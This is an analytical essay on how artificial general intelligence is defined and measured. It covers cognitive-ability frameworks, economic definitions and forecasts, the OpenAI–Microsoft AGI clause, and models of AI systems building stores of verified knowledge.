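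Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems and do not score any real model. They think existing benchmarks are inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to build new ones. They present the ten faculties as a hypothesis. Some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines, and machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with laser scanners.

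They write that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, which is too generous. It can match half the sample in each faculty, but not necessarily the same half. A system exactly at the median in every faculty would fully match only the people who are at or below the median in all ten. If the faculties were independent, this would be about one person in 1,000. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, which raises the figure, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be only about one in 11 (assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution).

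By the same reasoning, only about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten faculties. Requiring this of a machine would set a standard that most people don't meet. That may be a sensible margin for declaring AGI, but it is stricter than requiring the machine to match an average person.

### Which people set the standard

The three frameworks compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues (2023) use adults who have the skill in question, while Burnell and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Shane Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers. If one adult in ten in the second sample plays chess seriously, and those players beat everyone else, the median serious player is at the 95th percentile of the sample. A system at the 80th percentile of that sample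 would be well above average by the 2026 standard but not yet competent by the 2023 standard.

Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" is neither of these. They explain that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not someone with a university degree. Few people would qualify, since the tasks range from calculus and world history to musical judgement. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without them, it is hard to know whether a score of 57 per cent is far below a typical graduate's or close to it.

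Burnell and colleagues chose educated adults for a practical reason: they want to know how a system would cope in real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire at school. But this mixes intelligence with education. A bright farmer who left school at 12 would do badly on many of the tasks, though nobody would conclude that he lacked general intelligence. Nationality matters too. The 2025 examples include questions about the US civil rights movement and the US president, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their tests are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

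These people can serve as a reference point for comparing machines with each other, much as a particular metal bar once defined the metre. Any stable group would do, provided that everyone used the same one. But matching the group does not show that a machine has become generally intelligent, because a slightly different group would change the date on which the machine qualified.

### Using human tests on machines

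Psychologists have good evidence that their tests measure certain abilities in people, but that evidence may not apply to machines. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Nearly everyone can see the shapes clearly, so differences in scores mostly reflect differences in reasoning. According to Khoja and Hiscott, leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when they receive the same problems as text instead of pictures, which puts them ahead of most people. The picture version therefore seems to be partly a test of their visual perception. Khoja and Hiscott also describe an engineer's finding that models did much worse on ARC puzzles when he enlarged the grids without changing the logic, a change that people would barely notice.

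This helps the models only up to a point. If they struggle with visual perception, the low score still reveals a real weakness, but testers who recorded it as a weakness in reasoning would have misdiagnosed it. A text version might also make the problem easier in some cases, because whoever writes the description has already picked out the shapes that matter.

A deeper difficulty is that factor analysis can find only abilities that vary between people. Anything that all healthy adults do equally well will not appear as a factor, however important it is. For instance, nearly every adult can distinguish their employer's instructions from instructions in a letter they are reading, so no intelligence test needs to check this, but language models sometimes confuse the two. A list of abilities derived from differences between people may therefore omit some in which machines fall short.

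The general factor *g* has a similar limitation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence with little reference to psychologists, who already have a definition of it. But *g* describes a pattern of correlations across a population, so it is not a property of any single machine. Researchers can look for a general factor across many models, but they may find one simply because bigger models do better at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which a variety of AI capabilities rose with the amount of computing used in training.

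Human abilities correlate, so a person's results on some of them also justify some trust in those that nobody tested. GPT-5 scored 100 per cent in mathematics and zero in memory storage, which shows that this trust would be misplaced for machines. Testers therefore have to examine each of a machine's abilities separately.

Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that human tests might lack construct validity for machines, and wanted researchers to check this before using them. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by testing many narrow abilities, so that a strength is less likely to mask a weakness, and by recommending that graders rephrase questions to expose memorised answers. Burnell and colleagues want several tasks in different formats for each faculty, because a system that can reason about text, pictures and sounds is less likely to have succeeded through a quirk of one test. These precautions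 are sensible, but researchers would still need to show that a machine's score on a faculty predicts how well it handles real work, and Burnell and colleagues say this research remains to be done.

The frameworks also treat tools differently. Suppose a model keeps a diary in a file and reads it before each conversation, which lets it recall last week's film. Burnell and colleagues would count the diary, because they evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information, however it stores it. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably suspect a contortion, because they want to know whether the system has the underlying ability. Burnell and colleagues point out that if every tool counts, a search engine can turn a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching. But excluding all tools would require testers to decide which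 parts of an artificial system are its mind and which are its tools, although developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together.

### Speed and hearing

Hendrycks and colleagues give speed and auditory processing 10 points each, as much as reasoning. Including speed makes some sense for people, because those who process simple information quickly also tend to reason well. But a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware, so a company could raise its model's score by renting faster chips, without changing anything the model has learned.

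Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties for this reason, though they still want testers to measure it. They give the example of a self-driving car, which must recognise a hazard in time to avoid it. A system that needed a century to answer each question would be useless however good its answers were. Testers could compromise by setting a time limit for each task and giving no extra credit for finishing early.

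In discussing hearing, Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each additional one probably helps. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". That reason is hard to reconcile with their awarding points for recognising speech, keeping a beat and moving a mouse pointer quickly.

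Removing speed and hearing would raise GPT-5's average only from 57 to 60 per cent, since it scored 48 out of 80 on the other eight abilities. The choice of abilities could matter a great deal under a strict rule such as the geometric mean. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and went on to graduate from university and write several books. She could have earned few if any points for visual or auditory processing, and a zero in either would have made her geometric mean zero. Someone who regards 100 per cent as sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence can accept this result for Keller, but would then also have to accept that a machine with a low score might be generally intelligent.

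## Can AGI be defined by economic performance, and who certifies it?

Under economic definitions, a system counts as AGI if it can do the work that people do for pay. Employers often compare people with machines without a theory of cognition. A firm that replaces a bookkeeper with software wants to know whether the books balance and what the software costs, not whether the software has a working memory. Economic definitions extend this approach to the whole labour market.

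Economic definitions of AGI require a list of work rather than a list of human abilities. Somebody also has to decide when a system can do enough of that work, and that person or company may have a financial interest in the decision.

### From the employment test to OpenAI's Charter

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed the employment test in 2005 to replace the Turing test. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs the programs did acceptably.

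Nilsson argued that human-level AI would necessarily make it possible to automate most paid work. But automating that work wouldn't be sufficient to show that AI had reached human level, because thousands of special-purpose programs might do most paid work between them without any of them being general. Nilsson saw this difficulty and urged researchers to build a single system that could learn any of these jobs, as a person can.

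The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The plural "systems" leaves it unclear whether one system has to do all the work. The definition also doesn't specify whether the system must beat the average worker or the best one, or how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can have.

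Whether a system can do "most" work depends on whether one counts jobs, wages or tasks. In an economy of 60 care workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 office workers who earn $90,000, a system that could do all the office jobs and none of the care jobs could do 40 per cent of the jobs but 67 per cent of the work by wages. It would therefore be AGI if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs. If instead every job consists of ten equally long tasks and a system can do nine of the ten in each, it can do 90 per cent of the tasks but no complete job.

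The verdict also depends on which year's economy is the baseline. In 1850, more than half of American workers farmed. Machines now do most of what those workers did, but they are not considered generally intelligent. Using the current economy creates the opposite problem, because automation makes work cheaper. Suppose that paid work is worth $100 in total and a system can do $60 of it. If competition then cuts the price of that work by 90 per cent, and people buy the same amount as before, the system's share falls to $6 out of $46, or 13 per cent. The system no longer does most of the economically valuable work, even though its abilities have not changed.

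Fixing the baseline year in advance keeps the set of roles being counted from changing as the economy does. Some forecasters use a threshold of more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025. They still have to choose whether to measure that share by jobs, tasks or wages.

### How the definition changes the forecast

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys published AI researchers, asks about two economic milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence, is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), defines AGI as AI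 that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047 |

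*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), points out that the dates in the first two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. The gap is hard to make sense of because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to build machines for every occupation, so full automation of labour should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

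Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This would explain a delay, but AI Impacts' definition covers machines that *could* be built, whether or not anyone uses them. The wording of the questions is a likelier cause. Respondents considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before they answered the question about all occupations, which may have made them think of more obstacles. But Sarma and colleagues put the effect of different framings of one definition at 10 to 15 years, which would account for only part of the gap. At least one of the two dates must be a poor estimate of its milestone. (The RAND report states that language models did most of its drafting and that human researchers checked and revised it.)

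Both dates were also unstable. In one year, the forecasts of AI Impacts' respondents moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation.

The dates in the last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and reflect answers from April and May 2026. They apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance, so they are not directly comparable with the 2047 in the first row, even though the years are close. Combining the two medians gives very roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so an unconditional even chance would come some years later.

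The Institute's definition is stricter than AI Impacts' because it requires 90th-percentile performance in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one would be enough to block AGI. But it is looser because it leaves out mainly physical occupations such as bricklaying, which AI Impacts' "every task" includes. The forecasters were different people answering about two and a half years apart, so these figures don't show how much of the difference between the forecasts comes from the definitions. For comparison, the Metaculus questions, which rely on fixed tests, had median forecasts of 2028 and 2032 in July 2026.

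The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem of choosing a test by asking when most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. This makes the question easy to settle, but changes what people are forecasting. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a system meeting the definition will exist by 2050. She expects most panellists to recognise such a system with a probability of 80 per cent, and to declare AGI by mistake with a probability of 5 per cent if there isn't one. Her forecast should then be:

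**0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 50 per cent**

The ten-point difference reflects what she thinks of the panel and has nothing to do with AI progress. This is easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from the same panel after readers found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

### Measurements of paid work

Researchers can give an AI system paid work and see whether a client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index, released by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, does this with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including architectural drawings, video animation, product design and small computer games. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. Each AI agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether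 a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. No agent earned as much as $2,000 of the roughly $144,000 available, so the success rate by value was even lower, at under 1.4 per cent.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published much better results for AI on its own benchmark, GDPval. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GPT-5 did at least as well as the expert in about 39 per cent of comparisons, compared with a success rate of 1.7 per cent on Remote Labor Index projects.

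The two benchmarks have different tasks. A GDPval task is self-contained, comes with the necessary background and usually ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A freelance project is longer, often requires specialised software, and fails if one of its files is corrupt or missing. Both kinds of task are "economically valuable work", so a company could choose whichever benchmark suited its case.

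These scores are out of date. GPT-5.2 had reached about 71 per cent on GDPval by December 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of professional tasks. But none of these benchmarks samples the whole economy. Freelance platforms attract work that a client can hand to a stranger and receive back as a file, which excludes most nursing, teaching, building and management. To apply OpenAI's Charter definition, testers would need a weighted sample of all paid work.

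### Consequences, prices and laws

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) presents arguments for and against economic definitions. In their favour, such definitions tie an abstract debate to something people care about, since AGI matters largely because of what it would do to jobs, incomes and power. A finance ministry preparing for mass unemployment would learn little from a system's score on coloured-grid puzzles, but a great deal from finding out that the system could do half the country's paid work.

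The objection to defining AGI by economic performance is that economic value is not a cognitive property. A firm may replace a worker with a machine because it is cheap or works at night, even if it is far less able than the worker. A system could also match people at things nobody is hired to do, such as being a good friend, and an economic test would miss this.

Prices, laws and public opinion affect the result too. Suppose a system does a task for $8, while a worker costs $20 in one country and $5 in another. The system is cheaper only in the first country, but a fall in the price of chips could quickly make it cheaper in the second. If the law requires a licensed pharmacist to approve every prescription, software can't replace the pharmacist, however good it is. Lifts that needed no attendant were available in the early twentieth century, but many passengers distrusted them, and attendants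 kept their jobs for decades.

A defender can reply that the definition should depend on what a system *could* do, not on who uses it. AI Impacts takes this approach, which removes the effects of law and habit but still compares costs. OpenAI's Charter leaves out cost as well. Under that definition, a system that spent a million dollars on computing to write each excellent report would count as outperforming human report writers, even though it would be too expensive to replace them. Leaving out prices, laws and habits makes a definition better at isolating ability but worse at tracking the consequences that made an economic definition attractive. Aguilera Briones adds that, in practice, people may be unable to agree on what is feasible until someone has deployed the system.

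Another approach is to measure only the economic consequences. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in a February 2025 podcast quoted by The Decoder, and suggested watching for economic growth of around 10 per cent a year instead. Such growth would be hard to dispute, but it would be weak evidence about any particular system, and a war or an electricity shortage could prevent it even if AGI existed.

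### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on whether AGI had arrived. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. As Willison explains, Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to determine when that had happened. According to TechRadar, only OpenAI could trigger the clause ending those rights.

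In December 2024, The Information reported a more concrete test from an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totaled about $100 billion. Neither company has published this test. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had less discretion than TechRadar suggests.

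The $100 billion figure was the most that the earliest investors could receive, and it has no connection with intelligence. Had they negotiated a different limit, the contractual meaning of AGI would have changed with it. The figure makes good sense as a contract term, because it prevented OpenAI from escaping its obligations by declaring AGI before its systems could repay the people who had funded them. It fails as a definition, because a narrow system that chose advertisements very well might earn $100 billion, while a generally intelligent system that its owners gave away might earn nothing. The wording is also open to dispute, since somebody would have to judge whether a system had the *ability* to generate profits that it had not yet generated.

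OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now verify the declaration. The panel's decision would affect less than a declaration would have before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, as would the requirement that OpenAI sell programming access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

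OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration that AGI had been reached and Microsoft stood to lose, which explains why Microsoft would want a panel. But OpenAI did not disclose how the contract defined AGI, who would sit on the panel or who would choose them. Independent experts can check whether a system meets a definition, but if the definition is as open as the one in OpenAI's Charter, they have to supply most of the definition themselves, and the choice of experts may decide the result.

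The companies described the deadline differently. On an earnings call the next day, Microsoft told investors that its revenue share and exclusive rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030", whereas OpenAI had mentioned 2030 only in connection with research methods.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February that OpenAI's new funding and its partnership with Amazon had not changed their agreement (OpenAI, 2026). They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but again did not disclose the definition.

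Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could serve its products on any cloud. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel.

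| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to the reported profit test | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with verification by a panel | Exclusivity, access to research methods, revenue share |
| Since 27 April 2026 | No procedure announced | Nothing in the published terms |

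Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reports that the panel is gone and that OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) also read the new wording as the end of the clause. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the public documents do not explain the change or show whether the panel keeps any function. The contract is private, so outsiders can't be certain. But when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the AGI era in September 2026, he confirmed that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. By then, neither the licence nor the payments depended on whether AGI had been reached.

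### The DAF-AGI framework

The clause shows that who writes a definition of AGI, and who certifies that a system meets it, can matter as much as the definition's content. Aguilera Briones built his Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) to examine both. The two-part framework assesses whether a proposed definition would let independent people reach a public verdict on a given system.

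In the first part, an assessor grades the definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- *Operationalisability*: whether competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the result.
- *Generality*: whether it requires breadth, with the range of tasks fixed before anyone sees the scores.
- *Explicitness on autonomy*: whether it states if a system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts. Either answer earns a high grade, and silence earns a low one.
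- *Reference standard*: whether it specifies the people or the level of performance for comparison.
- *Procedural stability*: whether the same rule would give comparable verdicts over time.

The second part is an ungraded audit. The assessor records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who may revise the definition and with what disclosure. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate from the grades because an interest in the verdict doesn't make a definition wrong. He also never adds up the grades, since a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose.

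His audit of the Charter finds that OpenAI wrote the definition and could benefit from either verdict, since declaring AGI may help it raise money and denying it may help it avoid regulation. The Charter assigns nobody to certify AGI and gives outsiders no right of appeal, and OpenAI controls any revision. The same audit applied to the clause shows that the October 2025 panel improved certification but little else, because the public could neither read the full contract nor challenge a verdict.

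Certification can also lapse when a company changes its target. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, plan to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" at that point. A goal defined after the result would do badly on procedural stability.

Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that regulate AI by definitions they did not help write. He cites a 2025 index of 19 Latin American countries, which produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive about 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI. Mexico, unlike Microsoft, could not renegotiate the meaning of AGI with OpenAI. He wants each country to be able to examine a foreign definition, contest it and refuse a revision, but he doesn't want every country to write its own. He requires the same accountability of domestic authors, since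 a national ministry can have its own interests.

He tested the framework on a claim he wrote to summarize a common argument that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He used one example of each of five kinds of definition, along with evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Definition | Operational | General | Autonomy | Standard | Stable | Does it certify the claim? |
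|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

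Only the performance-based definition could certify the claim, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough and the systems did better on them. The economic definition could not settle the claim, because nobody had shown that AI could replace labour on the required scale. He also considered a sixth position, that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable, which cannot settle it either.

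His most useful observation is that the claim borrows the phrase "well-educated adult", which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, but sets a far easier standard. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match such a person across all ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero on one of them. The claim requires superiority only on "many" tasks. Someone who hears that AI has overtaken the well-educated adult may well imagine the harder standard.

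The overall result is less informative than it looks, because the performance-based definition in the first row was likely to fit the claim being tested. No organisation proposed that definition. Aguilera Briones assembled it from common formulations and from arguments that AGI had arrived, and the claim he tested is another such argument. His evidence on skill acquisition is also weak, even for its time. He relies on the best score in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, whose strict limit on computing power did not apply to the leading generative systems that the claim is about.

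Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all of the scoring himself. He acknowledges that he was evaluating his own design and that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted the framework. He has published rules for each grade so that others can repeat the exercise, but no independent assessor had done so when he wrote.

Another assessor could easily disagree with some of his grades. He rates Hendrycks and colleagues' definition high on operationalisability, on the grounds that independent testers could reproduce the results, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders might arrive at different totals. He also rates it high on its reference standard because population norms specify the well-educated adult, but Burnell and colleagues criticise it for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. If both grades fell to partial,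 the definition would score no better overall than Levels of AGI, and only Chollet's would still have three high grades.

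## Can a growing body of verified knowledge replace the question of arrival?

Companies and expert panels can argue over who certifies AGI because people expect it to arrive on a particular date. A gradualist would drop the date and measure progress by the growth of a body of verified knowledge. In the simplest version, an AI system proposes claims, a verifier checks them, and the system stores those that pass and uses them to work out more. If the store held 40,000 verified results one year and 90,000 the next, people could report both figures without deciding when the system became generally intelligent.

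The proposal has several advantages. Anyone can inspect the store, and a dispute about one entry doesn't affect the others, whereas a dispute about the definition of AGI affects every verdict. The measure also has no maximum score, so a system can't saturate it the way GPT-6 Astra saturated some benchmarks. Historians can similarly describe what chemists knew in 1800 and in 1900 without naming the day chemistry became a mature science.

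Building up verified knowledge still requires thresholds, because the verifier has to accept or reject each claim. But a wrong verdict on one claim does far less damage than a wrong verdict on AGI, as long as the mistake doesn't spread.

### Szegedy's programme for mathematics

The clearest example comes from *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019). Christian Szegedy, then at Google, wanted to build a system that reads mathematical papers and textbooks and turns them into statements and proofs that a computer can check. He called this autoformalization. He argued that anything people can specify precisely is open to mathematical reasoning, so a system that could learn any area of mathematics could probably learn any science that people had made precise enough.

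Translating papers directly into formal mathematics is fragile, because they contain mistakes and rely on definitions from textbooks. Szegedy's design therefore uses two models. One takes an image of a page and estimates where its formal version should lie in a coordinate space that places statements with similar meanings close together. The other derives new theorems from those the system has already proved, steering towards the estimated coordinates. When a non-trivial theorem lands close enough to the target, the system trains on the page and the theorem as a matching pair. Each proved theorem also becomes a starting point for further exploration.

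Mathematicians already benefit from this kind of accumulation. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that formalising a new result becomes faster as Lean's shared library, Mathlib, grows, because people can build on what is already there. Machines have also become much better at translating mathematics into formal language. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that language models could translate 25.3 per cent of a set of competition problems perfectly into formal statements. More recently, Scientific American reports, Math, Inc.'s system Gauss turned a research paper on the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean with no other help, though many areas of mathematics still lack the building blocks for such work.

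Szegedy wrote that a system able to learn to reason in virtually any area it encountered would be "a convincing demonstration of artificial general intelligence". He saw the store of verified knowledge as a means to that end and did not propose to measure intelligence by its size. He expected machines to surpass people in general reasoning within a decade. In Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, a critic of a similar prediction asks whether there is exactly one "human level". The question is fair, since Szegedy himself noted that mathematicians spend years becoming expert in only a few areas.

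He foresaw several ways the programme could fail. If the system's filter were too lax, it would train on its own mistranslations and produce worse ones. It might also formalise much of one field but never extend to another. In that case the store could keep growing for years while the system remained narrow.

### The NOVA model

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, describe such a loop mathematically. They assume a set of truths to discover, which might be proofs, useful molecules or scientific hypotheses, within a larger set of candidates that also contains errors. Each round has four steps:

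1. The system generates a batch of candidates at random, some with higher probability than others.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects each one.
3. The accepted candidates join the store.
4. Developers retrain the system on the store, which changes the probabilities for the next round.

Every candidate is either a truth that the store lacks, a truth already in it, or an error. If *M*, *A* and *U* are the probabilities of these three outcomes, then:

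**M + A + U = 1**

Only *M* represents progress. When *M* is small, the system mostly repeats itself or makes mistakes.

Avestimehr and colleagues prove that, if the number of truths is finite and the store starts without errors, it will eventually contain every truth and nothing else under four conditions:

- The store never loses a genuine result.
- The system keeps a sufficient chance of generating each truth it has not yet found.
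- The verifier accepts each undiscovered truth with at least some fixed minimum probability.
- The verifier never accepts an error.

The theorem gives no time limit, so "eventually" could mean longer than anyone can wait. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates one may still discover a great deal.

The condition on generating undiscovered truths is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of finding a certain theorem in the first round, but retraining on its earlier successes halves that chance every round. The system then has about an 81 per cent probability of never finding the theorem, however long it runs. If its chance were instead 1 per cent in every round, it would have a 99 per cent probability of finding the theorem within 460 rounds.

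Avestimehr and colleagues call the first outcome lock-in. They model retraining with the formula:

**new probability of x ∝ (old probability of x)^ρ × B(x)^(1 − ρ) × e^(γ·s(x))**

Here *s*(*x*) is a score that rewards candidates in the store or similar to them, and γ is the strength of that reward. *B* is a fixed base distribution, which developers might maintain by continuing to train on the original data. If ρ = 1, *B* has no effect, and early successes can lower the probability of undiscovered truths without limit. If ρ is below 1, each candidate's probability stays within a fixed factor of its value under *B*, provided that the scores are bounded and the system starts reasonably close to *B*. This prevents lock-in, but it doesn't help the system find a truth that has zero probability under *B*.

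People can help a system find new truths by suggesting directions, checking candidates or proposing their own. When discoveries are rare, the benefits of this help roughly multiply. If an expert's hints make new truths five times as common among the candidates, her checking raises the share of those truths that pass from 60 to 90 per cent, and her own proposals add another tenth, the store of verified knowledge gains about 8.25 times as many truths per round (5 × 1.5 × 1.1). Crediting all this growth to the system would greatly overestimate its ability.

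Growth also depends on spending. Suppose that a system encounters truths according to a power law, with the *j*-th most common truth appearing in proportion to *j*^(−α) for some α above 1. Suppose also that the share of candidates that are true and the share of truths that pass the check don't fall towards zero. The cost of *D* distinct discoveries then grows as *D*^α. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries cost about 100 times as much. A system with a constant budget that found 1,000 results in its first year would need about four years in total to reach 2,000, even if it had lost none of its ability. A company could hide this slowdown by buying more computing power. Avestimehr and colleagues stress that the law is not universal, and real discoveries may follow a different pattern.

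### How errors accumulate

The requirement that the verifier never accept an error is unrealistic in most fields, and even a small error rate matters when true candidates are rare, as they are among announced discoveries. Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is true, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of true candidates and 1 per cent of false ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 true ones and 99 of the 9,900 false ones pass, so only 47.6 per cent of the new entries are true.

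To find how accurate the verifier must be, let *r* be the share of new truths that it accepts and *c* the largest share of false entries that the store's users will tolerate. When discoveries are rare, Avestimehr and colleagues' limit is:

**tolerable false acceptance rate = r·M·c / (U·(1 − c))**

With *r* = 0.9, *M* = 0.01, *U* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.05, this gives about 0.05 per cent. The verifier could accept only about five of the 9,900 false candidates, rather than 99.

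The limit becomes stricter as the system uses up the easy discoveries. In the table below, every candidate that isn't a new truth is an error, and the verifier still accepts 90 per cent of truths:

| New truths among candidates | True share of new entries if the verifier accepts 1% of errors | False acceptance rate needed for 95% true entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.005% |
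| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.0005% |

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. A verifier that was once good enough can later fill the store with errors, even if it has become no less accurate. The trap is milder if the system makes fewer errors as it runs out of new truths, for example because it mostly repeats known results.

Checking every candidate twice can greatly reduce false entries if the two checks err independently. Only 1 false candidate in 10,000 then passes both, and in the original example the true share of new entries rises from 47.6 to 98.8 per cent. But a second run of the same verifier may well accept the same plausible mistake, so the second check needs to fail in different ways from the first, as an experiment does when it follows a calculation.

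Errors matter more in a store of knowledge than in a list of exam answers because later results depend on earlier ones, so the risk compounds. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign. Retraining makes the problem worse, since a system that learns from a false entry may generate more claims like it.

In NOVA's model, accepted claims stay in the store permanently. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, proposes a more flexible design, in which each claim has a source, the conditions under which it holds, and a status such as "admitted", "contested", "superseded" or "retracted". If two laboratories find different sugars attached to the same site on a protein, they may contradict each other or they may have studied different tissues, and a bare list of findings can't show which. Zappa's design makes correction possible, though Zappa admits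 that revising beliefs at scale has no settled practical solution. Keeping the store accurate also sometimes means shrinking it.

### Differences in verification between fields

Measuring the growth of verified knowledge favours mathematics, where a proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof. Avestimehr and colleagues contrast this with the search for molecules, where experiments sometimes mislead, and with new scientific hypotheses, where a test may take years or require instruments that nobody has built. A system that proposed true but untestable hypotheses would add almost nothing to its body of verified knowledge.

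Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the available checks in eight tiers. They consider whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true, and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right:

| Tier | What decides whether a claim passes | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| I | A proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that a computer can run | Programming |
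| III | A physical experiment or simulator | Robotic laboratories |
| IV | Cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | A learned or indirect measure of quality | Automated experiment loops |
| VI | A human expert | Work shared by people and AI |
| VII | Agreement between AI agents, or their logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | AI judges |

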